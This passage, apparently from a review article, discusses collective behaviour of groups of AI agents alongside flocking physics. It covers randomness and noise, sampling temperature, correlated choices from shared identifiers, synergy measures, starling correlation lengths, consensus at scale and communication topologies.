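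In the next experiment, Wang gave the agents a goal and let them decide whether and how to use randomness. Each agent on a triangular grid had six neighbours and took one of three roles. A neighbour with the same role counted as a conflict, and the team's goal was to have none. Agents that always take their best option can get stuck. Suppose an agent shares its role with one neighbour, while two neighbours have another role and three have the remaining one. Switching would leave it with two or three conflicts instead of one, so it keeps its role and the conflict remains.

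Wang offered agents a die, a tool that picks a role at random using weights the agent chooses. The prompt did not explain when to use it. In the stuck position, Claude Opus 5.5 left its role after rolling the die in 21 of 96 queries. DeepSeek did so in 4 of 2,096 queries, while GPT-6.2 Astra (496 queries) and Qwen (2,096 queries) never did. Without the die, no model left its role. Claude's average weights were 0.74 for staying, 0.26 for the switch that added one conflict and 0.003 for the switch that added two.

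Wang then filled a grid with 81 copies of each model. After 40 rounds from the same starting arrangement, the copies of GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek and Qwen were stuck at 17, 17 and 22 conflicts, respectively. The copies of Claude reached zero in round 22, and in round 34 from another starting arrangement. Along the way, the number of conflicts sometimes rose as agents temporarily accepted worse positions. The agents stopped rolling once there were no conflicts left.

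A magnet at a fixed temperature cannot do this, because noise strong enough to free a stuck site will also disturb a finished arrangement. Engineers who use random search therefore often lower the noise on a schedule. In Claude's case, noise occurred only where a conflict remained, and nobody had set a schedule.

Two successful runs of one model are limited evidence, but Wang had predicted the outcome from measurements of how single agents behaved. In simulations without a language model, a simple rule solved the grid 94% of the time with Claude's rates and at most 8% of the time with the other models' rates. Claude's own explanation was less accurate. When asked for a reason, it said that the neighbour with the same role faced the same choice, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. But neighbours on the grid never moved at the same time, and the die helped by letting agents out of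 positions where they were stuck.

### Lanes without a die

Randomness mattered less in the experiment with twelve agents on a three-lane track. Wang tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from two starting arrangements, once with the die and once without it. One-way lanes formed in all four of Claude's runs but in only one of GPT-6.2 Astra's, the run with the die and evenly spaced starting positions. The instructions did not assign directions to the lanes, and in the five runs where they formed, the inner lane was clockwise in three and anticlockwise in two.

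Two agents that meet head-on block each other if both swerve into the same cell. Identical agents in identical situations might do this forever, but the two usually see different surroundings. One may see a third agent that the other cannot, which can be enough to make them move differently. Without the die, two copies of Claude got past each other within one round in about half of such encounters, and two copies of GPT-6.2 Astra in about a fifth. When a blocked agent faced the same situation again in the next round, Claude's answer changed about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's about one time in twenty.

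The die therefore helped GPT-6.2 Astra, whose answers hardly varied. The average number of blocked agents per round fell from about three to less than one and a half. The die slowed Claude down, with lanes settling by rounds 72 and 76 instead of rounds 49 and 62. Each combination of model, die and starting arrangement was run only once, so chance may explain part of these differences.

Some of the variation may also have come from Wang's program. For every query, the program shuffled the lane names and the order of the cells to cancel out any preference for a name or a position in a list. A blocked agent therefore usually received a slightly different text even when its situation had not changed. If its answer depended on the labels, shuffling them would have made the answer vary at random.

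### Does sampling temperature act as noise?

Sampling temperature and physical temperature share more than a name. If a model's scores for two possible tokens differ by d, a program that samples at temperature T picks the higher-scoring token with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

This is the Ising formula with d in place of 2h. When d is 2, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability from 88% to 73%. When d is 20, the probability at T = 2 is still above 99.99%, so temperature has almost no effect on the choice. Models that reason before they answer may often have a large d, because the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning has reached a conclusion. Higher temperatures can then change the words of the reasoning without changing the decision, which would fit Wang's statement that temperature changed only the wording of answers. Wang had not published the data behind this statement as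 of November 2026.

For smaller models that answer with a single word, the effect varies. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran groups of up to 150 copies of one model at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0. Each agent had a list of words. In every interaction, a speaker picked a word from its list, and the program asked the listener, "Do we add w to the list?", where w was the word. If the listener said yes, both agents deleted all their other words. If it said no, it kept its list and added the word if it was new.

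In the classic version of this game, a listener accepts a word only if it already has it. A language model can make two kinds of error, rejecting a word it has or accepting one it does not have. Let π be the probability that it accepts a word it has, and φ the probability that it accepts a new one. For two competing words in a very large group, De Nobili and colleagues showed that the more common word tends to gain ground if

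3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

The three models responded differently to temperature. In Llama 3.1 8B, π fell from about 1.0 at the lowest temperature to 0.55 at the highest, while φ rose to about 0.5 early in the game. These changes made the expression negative at first, and groups took about four times as long to agree. In Mistral 7B, π stayed near one at every temperature and φ was small, so temperature did not affect how long groups took to agree. In Phi-3 14B, π fell from about 0.75 to 0.30 and φ stayed near zero.

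In groups of 150, Phi-3 agents agreed faster at higher temperatures, contrary to what one would expect. At the lowest temperature, agents built up lists of more than 30 words and had not agreed after 175,000 interactions. At the highest, their lists stayed short and soon shrank to one word. However, De Nobili and colleagues fitted a trend across all group sizes that showed slower agreement at higher temperatures, though with a large margin of error, so the effect of temperature on Phi-3 remains unclear.

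The wording of the question may also have mattered. Someone who took the question literally would add new words and refuse to add words already on the list. Mistral did the reverse. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings, but their results with this one prompt support their warning against treating temperature as a universal "noise knob". Researchers who need to know how noisy a group is should measure how often agents depart from their usual response, because they can't infer this from the temperature setting alone.

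### One identifier for the whole group

Agents that cannot produce random numbers may look for something random in their context. If they all find the same thing, their errors are no longer independent. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested this with groups of four copies that could not communicate. Each agent chose whether to participate in an activity, and the group's goal was to keep the following loss as small as possible:

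loss = (share that participates − 1/3)²

If each of the four agents participates independently with probability 1/3, all four will make the same choice in 21% of groups ((1/3)⁴ + (2/3)⁴), and the average loss will be 0.056. If they all act on one random decision, each agent will still participate a third of the time, but the average loss will be 0.222, four times as high.

Ezaki and colleagues added a long random identifier to the prompt, like those software uses to label records. They ran 64 groups of four agents for each model and condition. When each agent had its own identifier, losses were close to those of independent choices. When all four agents had the same identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous in 91% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash's in 88%, compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices at the same rates. Average losses with the shared identifier were 0.21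 and 0.19.

The agents seem to have used the identifier as a random number. In earlier tests on single agents, both models tended to participate when the identifier was in the lowest third of its possible range. Ezaki and colleagues used those tests to predict the losses before running the groups, and the predictions were close. GPT-6 Luna followed such rules less consistently, and only 33% of its groups with a shared identifier were unanimous.

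Identical prompts alone did not produce this effect. Without any identifier, 39% of GPT-6 Sol's four-copy groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected if each copy had decided independently at Sol's participation rate. The copies behaved almost independently until the prompt included something that looked random. Gemini never participated without an identifier, so its groups cannot be used for this comparison.

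Agents with different identifiers can also make similar choices if the identifiers share a pattern. Some identifiers begin with their creation time, which puts all those created in 2026 near the bottom of the range. When agents had different identifiers of this type, about 95% participated instead of a third. In a follow-up, Ezaki and colleagues told agents to choose randomly and independently. Groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous in 61% of cases for Sol and 69% for Gemini, compared with the expected 18% and 40%.

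This corresponds to a single error in the flocking model that turns every particle at once. Someone who measured only order would conclude that these agents had coordinated, although their agreement made them worse at the task. Counting how often each agent participated would not reveal the problem either.

### A guessing game that requires different roles

Some tasks are impossible for agents that always act alike. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, an agent sees its own past guesses and whether the total was too high or too low. It does not know what the others guessed or how many agents are playing.

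Suppose ten agents must each guess a number so that their guesses add up to 84. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low, and if they all then guess 9, it is 90, which is too high. Agents that always make the same guess as each other will alternate between these totals forever. They can reach 84 only if they guess differently, for example if six guess 8 and four guess 9. Groups of people can reliably solve this game by settling into different roles.

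Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents at sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. Each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%. One would expect some randomness to help in a game that penalises identical behaviour.

The main experiment had 600 groups of ten agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what others might guess and to complement them.

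### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

To find out whether the agents formed more than a collection of individuals, Riedl looked for synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain the idea by dividing the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

total information = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

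Redundant information is available from either source, like the time on two clocks that agree. Unique information is available from only one source, and synergistic information requires both. For example, if two people each toss a coin, you have to see both coins to know whether they match.

Standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers must also define one part, usually redundancy. Different definitions can produce different amounts of synergy for the same data.

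Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess and classed the result as high or low. One measure calculates, for every pair of agents, how much synergistic information their present guesses give about their next ones. Another compares how well the group's total error predicts its own next value with how well the individual agents predict it:

information from the group error − sum of the information from each agent

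A positive result means that the group error contains information beyond the sum of the agents' separate contributions. Shared information lowers the result because the measure subtracts it once for every agent. If the next error carried one bit of information, and the group error and each of ten copies predicted it perfectly, the result would be 1 − 10 = −9 bits. A negative value for a group of copies can therefore reflect redundancy and does not rule out synergy. Riedl also calculated how much any three agents together reveal about the next group error, and how much the third adds to the best pair.

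### Shuffling agents and rounds

Any of these measures can be positive by chance, especially in short games, so Riedl compared the real values with values from shuffled data. One test swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the round's total the same, but an agent that usually guesses low no longer does so consistently. If the measure falls after the swap, it depended on lasting individual roles.

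The other test changes the timing. The main text describes it as shifting agents' records relative to one another, which preserves each agent's own behaviour but breaks its coordination with the rest. The appendix instead describes moving blocks of rounds for all agents together. This tests something different, because it keeps everyone's guesses from the same round together and mainly destroys the order of events. Even agents that only follow the public feedback will produce some order, so as a further check Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that each searched for the midpoint without taking account of the others.

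| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group error predicts more than the agents do separately | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker evidence |
| Three agents together predict the next group error | No | No | Yes |

The evidence for synergy comes mostly from pooling many groups. On the measure based on group error, only about 3.5% of groups individually showed significant synergy at the 5% level, though the combined result was highly significant. The results for pairs also depended on the method. When Riedl used three categories of guess instead of two and subtracted a simple trend over time, synergy was significant with the plain and persona prompts but not with the third. When he instead subtracted the behaviour of the midpoint programs, synergy was significant only with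 the third prompt. Riedl considers the second test stricter and more relevant, but the result needs confirmation from other data because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

Thinking about others most clearly made the agents more predictable as a group. Adding a third agent to the best pair provided almost no extra information, so most of this predictability was redundant. Riedl suggests that the agents aligned themselves with the shared feedback while keeping different roles. He tested for such roles with statistical models like those in the fish studies, checking whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others or changed their guesses faster. These differences were most common with the third prompt and least common with the plain one.

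Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so better coordination by these measures did not clearly lead to better results. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better. This fits the task, in which agents need a common aim and different numbers. The analysis used only the first ten rounds, because successful groups stop early and would otherwise have had less time to develop synergy.

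Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the prompt, and mostly alternated between too high and too low. The other three succeeded in 51% to 75%. For three of the four models, success was higher with a persona alone than with a persona plus an instruction to think about others. Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in their reasoning because they could not reconcile the advice to guess the midpoint with feedback that depended on everyone else. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

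The choice of personas made no detectable difference, so it seems to have been enough that the agents had different ones. All of these models are now old, and the evidence comes from one game with very limited feedback. The agents could influence each other only through that feedback, and they all received the same feedback, so it is hard to distinguish coordination from similar reactions to the same signal.

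### Whether copies can supply synergy

Riedl and Rosas argue that a system needs differentiated parts to produce synergy. They think parts that are "perfectly synchronized, cloned, or otherwise highly coupled" can supply only redundant information. If this applied to all agents with the same weights, copies in a group could serve only as backups for one another.

Agents that share weights can still produce synergy. Suppose two copies of a model each read a different file, and each file is equally likely to use metric or imperial units. The files work together only if their units match. One report does not show whether they match, but the two reports together do. All of the information about compatibility is therefore synergistic, even though both reports come from the same model. If both copies had read the same file, the second report would only have repeated the first.

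Riedl and Rosas allow for this case, because they also accept parts that are "modularized by context". But copies can provide synergistic information even in identical contexts, as long as their random choices are independent. Suppose each of two copies picks one of two files to edit, with equal probability. Neither choice alone reveals whether they will edit the same file, but the two together do. This meets the definition of synergy, even though the agents have not coordinated and will clash half of the time.

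The argument therefore holds for copies whose outputs always vary together, which having the same weights does not guarantee. Ezaki and colleagues' groups could meet or fail this condition. Four copies of GPT-6 Sol made nearly independent choices when they had private identifiers, so finding out how many would participate required asking all four. Asking one was usually enough when they shared an identifier.

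## Correlation over distance when there is no physical space

In a flock, the correlation between two birds depends on how far apart they are. Physicists use this to judge how far the effects of one bird's turn can spread, and the best-known measurement comes from starlings over Rome. When several AI agents act on one shared identifier, however, every pair is equally correlated.

### The starling measurement

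Cavagna and colleagues filmed starlings at ten frames a second from the roof of a museum near one of the birds' winter roosts. They analysed 24 flocks, which had 122 to 4,268 birds and measured 9 to 86 metres across.

They first subtracted the flock's average velocity from the velocity v of each bird, which leaves the bird's deviation u:

uᵢ = vᵢ − (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)/N

This step removes the order that polarization measures. Two birds then count as similar if, for example, both drift slightly east of the flock's course, but not just because both fly north with the flock.

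For every pair of birds, Cavagna and colleagues then calculated the inner product of the two deviations, which is positive if they point the same way, negative if they point in opposite ways and zero if they are at right angles. Averaging over all pairs at about the same distance r gives the correlation function:

C(r) = average of uᵢ · uⱼ over pairs at distance r

Cavagna and colleagues scaled C(r) to equal one at distance zero. In the starling flocks, it was close to one for near neighbours and fell with distance, becoming negative for birds far apart. They took the distance at which it crossed zero as the correlation length, which matched the typical size of the regions in which birds deviated together. One flock of 1,246 birds consisted of two such regions, with opposite deviations.

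The main result was that the correlation length for velocity grew in proportion to the length of the flock, at a ratio of about 0.35. For speed, the ratio was 0.36. Earlier work on starlings had found that each bird responds directly to only about seven neighbours, so the correlations extended far beyond direct interaction. Physicists call such correlations scale-free because their range has no fixed length.

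The deviations in any group add up to zero, so C(r) has to be negative somewhere, and the zero crossing alone is not evidence of anything. Cavagna and colleagues therefore tested artificial data. They kept the birds' positions but replaced the deviations with random ones whose correlation faded over a distance they chose. When that distance was short, C(r) dropped to zero and stayed there, and the correlation length did not grow with the flock. The artificial data resembled real flocks only when the chosen distance exceeded the length of the flock.

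Cavagna and colleagues conclude that a change in one starling's behaviour affects every other bird in the flock, however large the flock is, and that this lets the flock respond to a predator as a whole. They suggest that flocks behave like systems at a critical point, the boundary between order and disorder. Fluctuations in a magnet also become correlated over long distances at its critical point.

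A correlation length proportional to flock size shows that deviations vary smoothly across the whole flock, but something other than interaction between birds could cause this. Suppose evenly spaced birds fly in a line and the wind shifts each bird slightly more than the one before it, by the same increment each time. C(r) would then cross zero at 1/(1 + √3), or 0.37, of the line's length, however long the line was and even if the birds ignored each other.

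### The dispute over criticality

Cavagna and colleagues also considered a second explanation, in which the birds copy their neighbours with very little error. They thought criticality more likely because of the result for speed. In *Colloquium*, a review of criticality in living systems, Muñoz (2018) explains why speed matters. A flock can fly equally well in any direction, so nothing pulls its heading back to a particular value, and little opposes gradual differences in heading across the flock. Long-range correlations in direction can therefore occur in any well-ordered flock. Speed has a preferred value, so this explanation doesn't account for long-range correlations in speed.

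*Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) fitted a model only to the average correlation between near neighbours, and the model also reproduced the correlations across whole flocks. Long-range correlations therefore do not require birds to watch distant flockmates. *Boundary information inflow enhances correlation in flocking* (2012) proposed instead that information entering at the edge of the flock strengthens the correlations inside it.

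Cavagna, Culla and colleagues (2021) ran the most thorough test so far in *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control*, adding new flocks and extending the range of sizes to 10–3,000 birds. Speed correlations were again scale-free, but polarization was typically above 0.9, far from the boundary between order and disorder. They conclude that this rules out criticality in the usual sense.

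Cavagna, Culla and colleagues then asked what could keep starlings close to their cruising speed of about 12 metres a second and still allow long-range correlations. Most models use a force like a spring, which pulls a bird's speed back in proportion to its deviation from cruising speed. A weak spring allows long-range correlations but makes small simulated flocks fly much too fast, while a strong spring corrects the speed but shortens the correlations. In simulations, a force that nearly vanishes for small deviations and rises steeply for large ones reproduced both the speed and the long-range correlations of real flocks. This model has a critical point at zero noise, so a flock with little noise is both highly ordered and correlated over long distances. The two explanations from the original study are therefore no longer alternatives. The researchers chose the simplest force that worked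 and accept that others might work too.

Long-range correlations can occur in groups that do not fly in formation. Muñoz reports that the correlation length also grows with group size in wild swarms of midges, which hover around a spot. Experiments with laboratory swarms found no sign of criticality, possibly because the swarms were too small.

### What the measurement needs from space

The starling measurement needs a distance between each pair of members that doesn't depend on the behaviour under study. These distances must take many different values, because a curve with one or two points cannot show how correlation falls with distance. The group must also be much larger than the range over which members respond to each other directly. Otherwise, a long correlation length shows only that all the members can see each other.

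Giving agents positions does not guarantee all of this. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents stood on a line and had to gather in one place, but each agent's prompt included the positions of all the others. Any correlation between the two ends of the line could have come from agents at one end responding directly to agents at the other. The SwarmBench agents saw only a five-by-five block of a larger grid, so they are more like birds in this respect.

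Most groups of agents have no positions, so a researcher who wants a correlation length has to find another kind of distance.

### Steps between agents

The most natural candidate for distance is the number of steps a message takes to get from one agent to another. If A and C never exchange messages but both exchange messages with B, A and C are two steps apart.

In *Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles*, Schubring and Ohmann (2013) measured correlation in a simulated flock by the number of neighbour-to-neighbour steps between particles rather than physical distance. They divided the plane into regions, each containing all the points closest to one particle. Particles in adjacent regions were neighbours and aligned with each other, with some noise. The correlation length was the number of steps at which the correlation function first reached zero.

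Schubring and Ohmann tested flocks with a polarization above 0.9, far from the noise level at which order broke down. The correlation length still grew almost in proportion to the width of the flock. They point out that even a system with a finite correlation length can appear scale-free if that length is large compared with the observed groups. They therefore doubt that the starling data establish criticality.

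Counting steps worked here because the network was built from positions in a plane. Schubring and Ohmann assumed that the number of steps between particles far apart is proportional to the ordinary distance between them. A network of agents need not resemble a plane, and the number of available distances depends on which agents exchange messages with each other.

| How 100 agents are linked | Average steps between two agents | Most steps |
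|---|---|---|
| In a chain | 34 | 99 |
| On a 10-by-10 grid with opposite edges joined | 5 | 10 |
| At random, with ten links each | About 2 | 3 or 4 |
| All through one coordinator | 2 | 2 |
| In a group chat | 1 | 1 |

Steps between agents can stand in for physical distance, and this works best in a chain. Suppose each agent reads only the previous agent's yes or no, repeats it 95% of the time and reverses it 5% of the time. Over many runs, the correlation between two agents d steps apart is 0.9ᵈ, which is 0.9 for neighbours, 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. Each agent responds directly only to the one before it, but answers stay noticeably correlated over about ten steps. In a chain of five agents, the first and last would still have a correlation of 0.66, so the chain would be too short to show where the correlation ends.

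One could also use a grid, such as De Nobili's lattice, and plot correlation directly against steps instead of relying on an exponent that matched a magnet's by coincidence. With random links, a hundred agents give only three or four distinct distances, too few to tell a gradual decline from a steep one. A larger network helps little, because the average number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. A thousand agents with ten random links each are about three steps apart.

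In a group chat, every pair of agents is one step apart, so the correlation function has only one value, C(1). No amount of data can show how correlation decays with distance in such a group. The standard physics model for this case is the Curie–Weiss magnet, in which every site interacts equally with every other. The magnet can be ordered or disordered, but all its sites are equally far apart.

The number of steps between two agents can also depend on direction, unlike a distance in metres. If a verifier reads a planner's messages but the planner never reads the verifier's, information reaches the verifier in one step but has no route back. A researcher who treats such links as two-way will combine pairs that could influence each other with pairs that could not.

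### Turns between messages

Even in a group chat, the number of turns between two messages can serve as a distance. A researcher can correlate an agent's deviation in one turn with its own or another agent's deviation several turns later. This gives a correlation time, which indicates how long a deviation lasts but not how far it spreads through the group.

Correlation times are also difficult to estimate from short records. *Correlation functions as a tool to study collective behaviour phenomena* (Grigera, 2021) shows that subtracting a series' own average forces its correlation function to cross zero, however slowly the real correlation fades. A short series can therefore appear to have lost its correlation when it is still highly correlated. In a simulated example, even a record ten times as long as the correlation time gave a distorted curve. Estimating the first part of the curve roughly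 right required a record of 20 to 50 correlation times, and a good estimate at longer delays required about 1,000.

If an agent's deviations last three turns, the lower requirement is a record of 60 to 150 turns. El and colleagues' discussions had eight rounds. Grigera recommends repeating the calculation with records of different lengths, because a result that changes with record length is not yet reliable.

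Another drawback of turns is that an agent with the full transcript in its context can read the first message word for word at turn fifty. The message's influence may therefore persist and end abruptly when the program shortens the transcript. The correlation time would then measure how much text the program keeps.

### Differences in topic or meaning

Embeddings give a numerical distance between any two texts, but using it in place of metres can make an analysis circular. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* uses embedding similarity to measure consensus. If a researcher also used that similarity as the distance between agents, agents close together would agree by definition, and agreement would decrease with distance in any group.

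The distance between agents and their behaviour must be measured from different data. For example, a researcher could calculate distances by comparing the agents' instructions before a discussion, then measure how the agents vote. But agents with similar instructions may vote alike without any contact, much as animals in similar habitat may move alike. To account for this, the researcher would have to run the same discussion many times and subtract each agent's usual vote. If agents with similar instructions still depart from their usual votes together, they may be responding to each other.

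The distance between two agents' topics in an embedding space may have little to do with whether the agents are in contact. A bird has trouble seeing a flockmate on the far side of a large flock, but an agent can read a message on an unfamiliar topic as easily as one on its usual topic. Topic limits contact only if something enforces the limit, such as a feed that shows agents only posts similar to their own. A researcher can then measure distance using the feed's selection rule instead of choosing an embedding model.

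### The negative correlation in small groups

Teams of agents are often much smaller than flocks, and subtracting the group's average distorts the results for small groups. Let u now stand for a single number, such as the difference between an agent's score for a plan and the group's average score. The deviations add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too:

0 = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N)² = sum of uᵢ² + sum of uᵢuⱼ over pairs with i ≠ j

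The second sum must therefore be exactly as negative as the first is positive. It has N(N − 1) terms, because it counts each pair in both orders, while the first has N. Dividing the average product by the average square gives

average pair correlation = −1/(N − 1)

Suppose five agents score a plan 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The average score is 7, the deviations from it are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and the average squared deviation is 4. Multiplying the deviations for each of the ten pairs of agents gives products that average −1, so the correlation is −1 divided by 4, or −1/4. Any five scores that are not all equal give the same result.

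The average correlation is therefore −0.25 for five agents and −0.11 for ten. For 122 birds, the smallest of the original starling flocks, it is −0.008, which is negligible. If the members of a group are independent, every pair has the same expected correlation, so the expected correlation equals this average at every distance. Five independent agents in a chain would have a C(r) of 1 at zero steps and about −0.25 at one to four steps. A straight line between the first two points crosses zero at 0.8 steps. Someone might mistake this for a correlation length, or take the negative values as evidence that the agents tend to contradict each other.

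In a group chat, all pairs of agents are at the same distance, so C(1) is always exactly −1/(N − 1). It depends only on the number of agents, N, and is the same whether they copy or ignore each other.

The problem arises because the average is estimated from the same few agents whose deviations are measured from it. Grigera describes an alternative, which is to first estimate the average from many observations of the system under the same conditions. This is hard with a wild flock but easy with agents, because an operator can run the same discussion 100 times. For five independent agents with the same usual answer, subtracting the average of all 500 answers gives an expected correlation of −1/499, or about −0.002. If the agents have different usual answers, the researcher should subtract each agent's own average across runs. Every run must use the same question, because mixing questions makes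 independent copies look correlated.

This method preserves shifts shared by all the agents, which the starling method removes. If all five agents score the plan two points higher than usual in one run, subtracting that run's average hides the shift, but subtracting the average over all runs keeps it. The resulting correlation measures how strongly the agents vary together. In a group chat, it is still a single number with no associated length, but it now depends on what the agents do.

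### How consensus changes with group size

The starling study compared groups of different sizes, and researchers can do the same with AI agents without measuring distances. Order and consensus are defined for a group chat as well as for a flock, so researchers can measure how both change as agents join.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested groups of up to 1,000 copies of one model. Half the agents started with one opinion and half with another, and neither opinion was better. A program repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory. The opinions had meaningless names, which the program swapped at random, because the models chose "yes" far more often than "no".

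Let m be the average vote, with the two opinions scored +1 and −1. For nearly all of the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At β = 0, agents choose at random. At β = 2, an agent facing a 60 to 40 split has a 69% chance of choosing the majority opinion. The group stays disordered if β is below 1, while most agents come to share an opinion if it is above 1. However, the group becomes unanimous within a reasonable time only if β is greater than about half the natural logarithm of N.

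The logarithm appears because an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β) even when everyone else agrees, so the expected number of dissenters grows with the size of the group and equals one when β is half the logarithm of N. At β = 2, the probability is 1.8%. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at a time and can easily become unanimous by chance, whereas a group of 1,000 has about 18. The larger group would almost never be unanimous, but it would stay ordered, with an average vote that settles at about 0.96, the same as the average polarization of the starling flocks.

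In most models, β also fell as the group grew. Combining the two effects, De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could reach unanimity. This critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have larger critical sizes. All of these models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

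Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the measurement with six models to find out why β falls. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, it fell with group size because the agents became worse at following weak majorities, though they still followed a majority of 75 to 25. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even weak majorities perfectly at every size, and DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. He concludes that the critical size reflects a limit of perception, in that the model has trouble extracting a narrow majority from a long list. He also notes that no correlation length grows without limit at this size, so it is not the kind of critical point physicists look for in flocks.

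The tally experiment is good evidence that long lists cause the decline, but less clear evidence that perception does. In another test, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its performance did not decline with group size. He takes this as support for the perception explanation. But if the model can identify the majority in a long list, it may instead have trouble using that information when it chooses an opinion. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found that performance on simple counting tasks showed no major difference between models or list lengths, and they attributed the decline to the social situation in the prompt.

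The two studies also define the critical size differently. Itkin uses the size at which β falls below 1 and order disappears, and DeepSeek has no critical size by that definition. De Marzo and colleagues use a standard of unanimity, under which a constant β of 1.9 gives a critical size of about 45 agents.

Larger groups can also become more predictable. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had copies of one model play a naming game like Bin Tareaf's, with random pairs and a memory of five interactions, but with only two words. Each agent in a pair gained 100 points if both chose the same word and lost 50 if they did not. An agent's memory can have 1,365 different contents. Flint and colleagues recorded how likely four models were to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities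 to simulate groups of more than 10,000 agents without calling the model each time.

Nearly all groups reached consensus, but their size affected which word they chose. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups of 3 that reached consensus settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of 10 in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. An order parameter would not show this change, because it equals one at the end of each of these runs. To detect it, researchers have to compare the outcomes of many runs.

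Flint and colleagues explain that in a small group, a word can win because a few early choices happen to favour it. In a large group, these accidents average out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winner was not always the word that single agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so testing only single agents or very small groups would have led to the wrong prediction. A few large groups of Llama agents never reached consensus, for example on "old" and "young".

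De Marzo and colleagues found that consensus becomes harder in large groups, while Flint and colleagues found that it usually still forms and becomes more predictable. The results probably differ because of what each agent reads. In the first study, the list of opinions gets longer with every agent that joins. In the second, an agent's context never contains more than five past interactions, regardless of group size. A researcher could test this explanation by showing each agent a random sample of, say, 20 opinions and keeping that number fixed as the group grows.

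## Designed communication structures and self-organized interaction

Whoever sets up a group of AI agents decides how many opinions each agent reads, which agents can read which others' messages (the communication topology), and when and in what order the agents act (the turn schedule). A flock has no such topology or schedule, because birds' contacts arise from their own movements. A network measured in a flock therefore describes the birds' behaviour, while one measured in a team of agents may describe only the program that runs the team.

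### How animals come into contact

A starling responds to about seven flockmates, and these change as birds overtake one another or drop back. The contacts affect how the birds move, which in turn changes the contacts. Researchers have to infer this network of contacts from trajectories. *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* describes a study of frightened fish in which the network's properties were the main factor in how often and how far alarm spread through a school. It adds that nobody fully understands how behaviour spreads through moving groups.

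Researchers usually draw such networks as links between pairs, which suits a fight between two animals better than an alarm call heard by many. *Not your private tête-à-tête* points out that these links leave out eavesdroppers and animals that signal differently because they have an audience. Similarly, if one message in a group chat reaches four AI agents, drawing four separate links hides that they all read the same text and may react alike because of it.

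Werfel (2026), in *Fluid thinking about collective intelligence*, classifies groups by whether their members keep the same neighbours. The units of a neural network or a wireless sensor network usually do, whereas two ants or mobile robots may meet once and never again. Mobile groups can still learn collectively, partly by changing their environment. AI agents can belong to either class. An operator can fix their links for a whole run, give them new partners every round, or provide a shared board. Agents that write to a board or a shared file are also changing their environment.

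### Common designs

| Design | Who reads whom | Turn schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with workers | The coordinator reads every worker, and workers read only the coordinator | Coordinator, then workers (often in parallel), then coordinator |
| Chain | Each agent reads the one before it, or all earlier ones | Fixed order |
| Debate in rounds | Every agent reads the others' answers | All at once or in a fixed order, for a set number of rounds |
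| Group chat | Everyone reads everything | A rule or another model picks the next speaker |
| Shared board | Whoever opens the board reads it | None |

Coordinators were already common in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists products such as Claude Code, which hands parts of a task to subagents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes communication (passing messages) from coordination (steering the work). A coordinator steers by dividing up the task and checking progress, while agents in a debate steer through the same messages they use to exchange information. The paper also includes a design in which agents work in parallel without communicating, which can serve as a baseline for the others.

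### A coordinator and four workers

Suppose a coordinator sends a task to each of four workers, each worker sends back a result, and the workers cannot read one another's messages. A researcher can draw a link between any two agents that exchanged messages and calculate the standard network measures.

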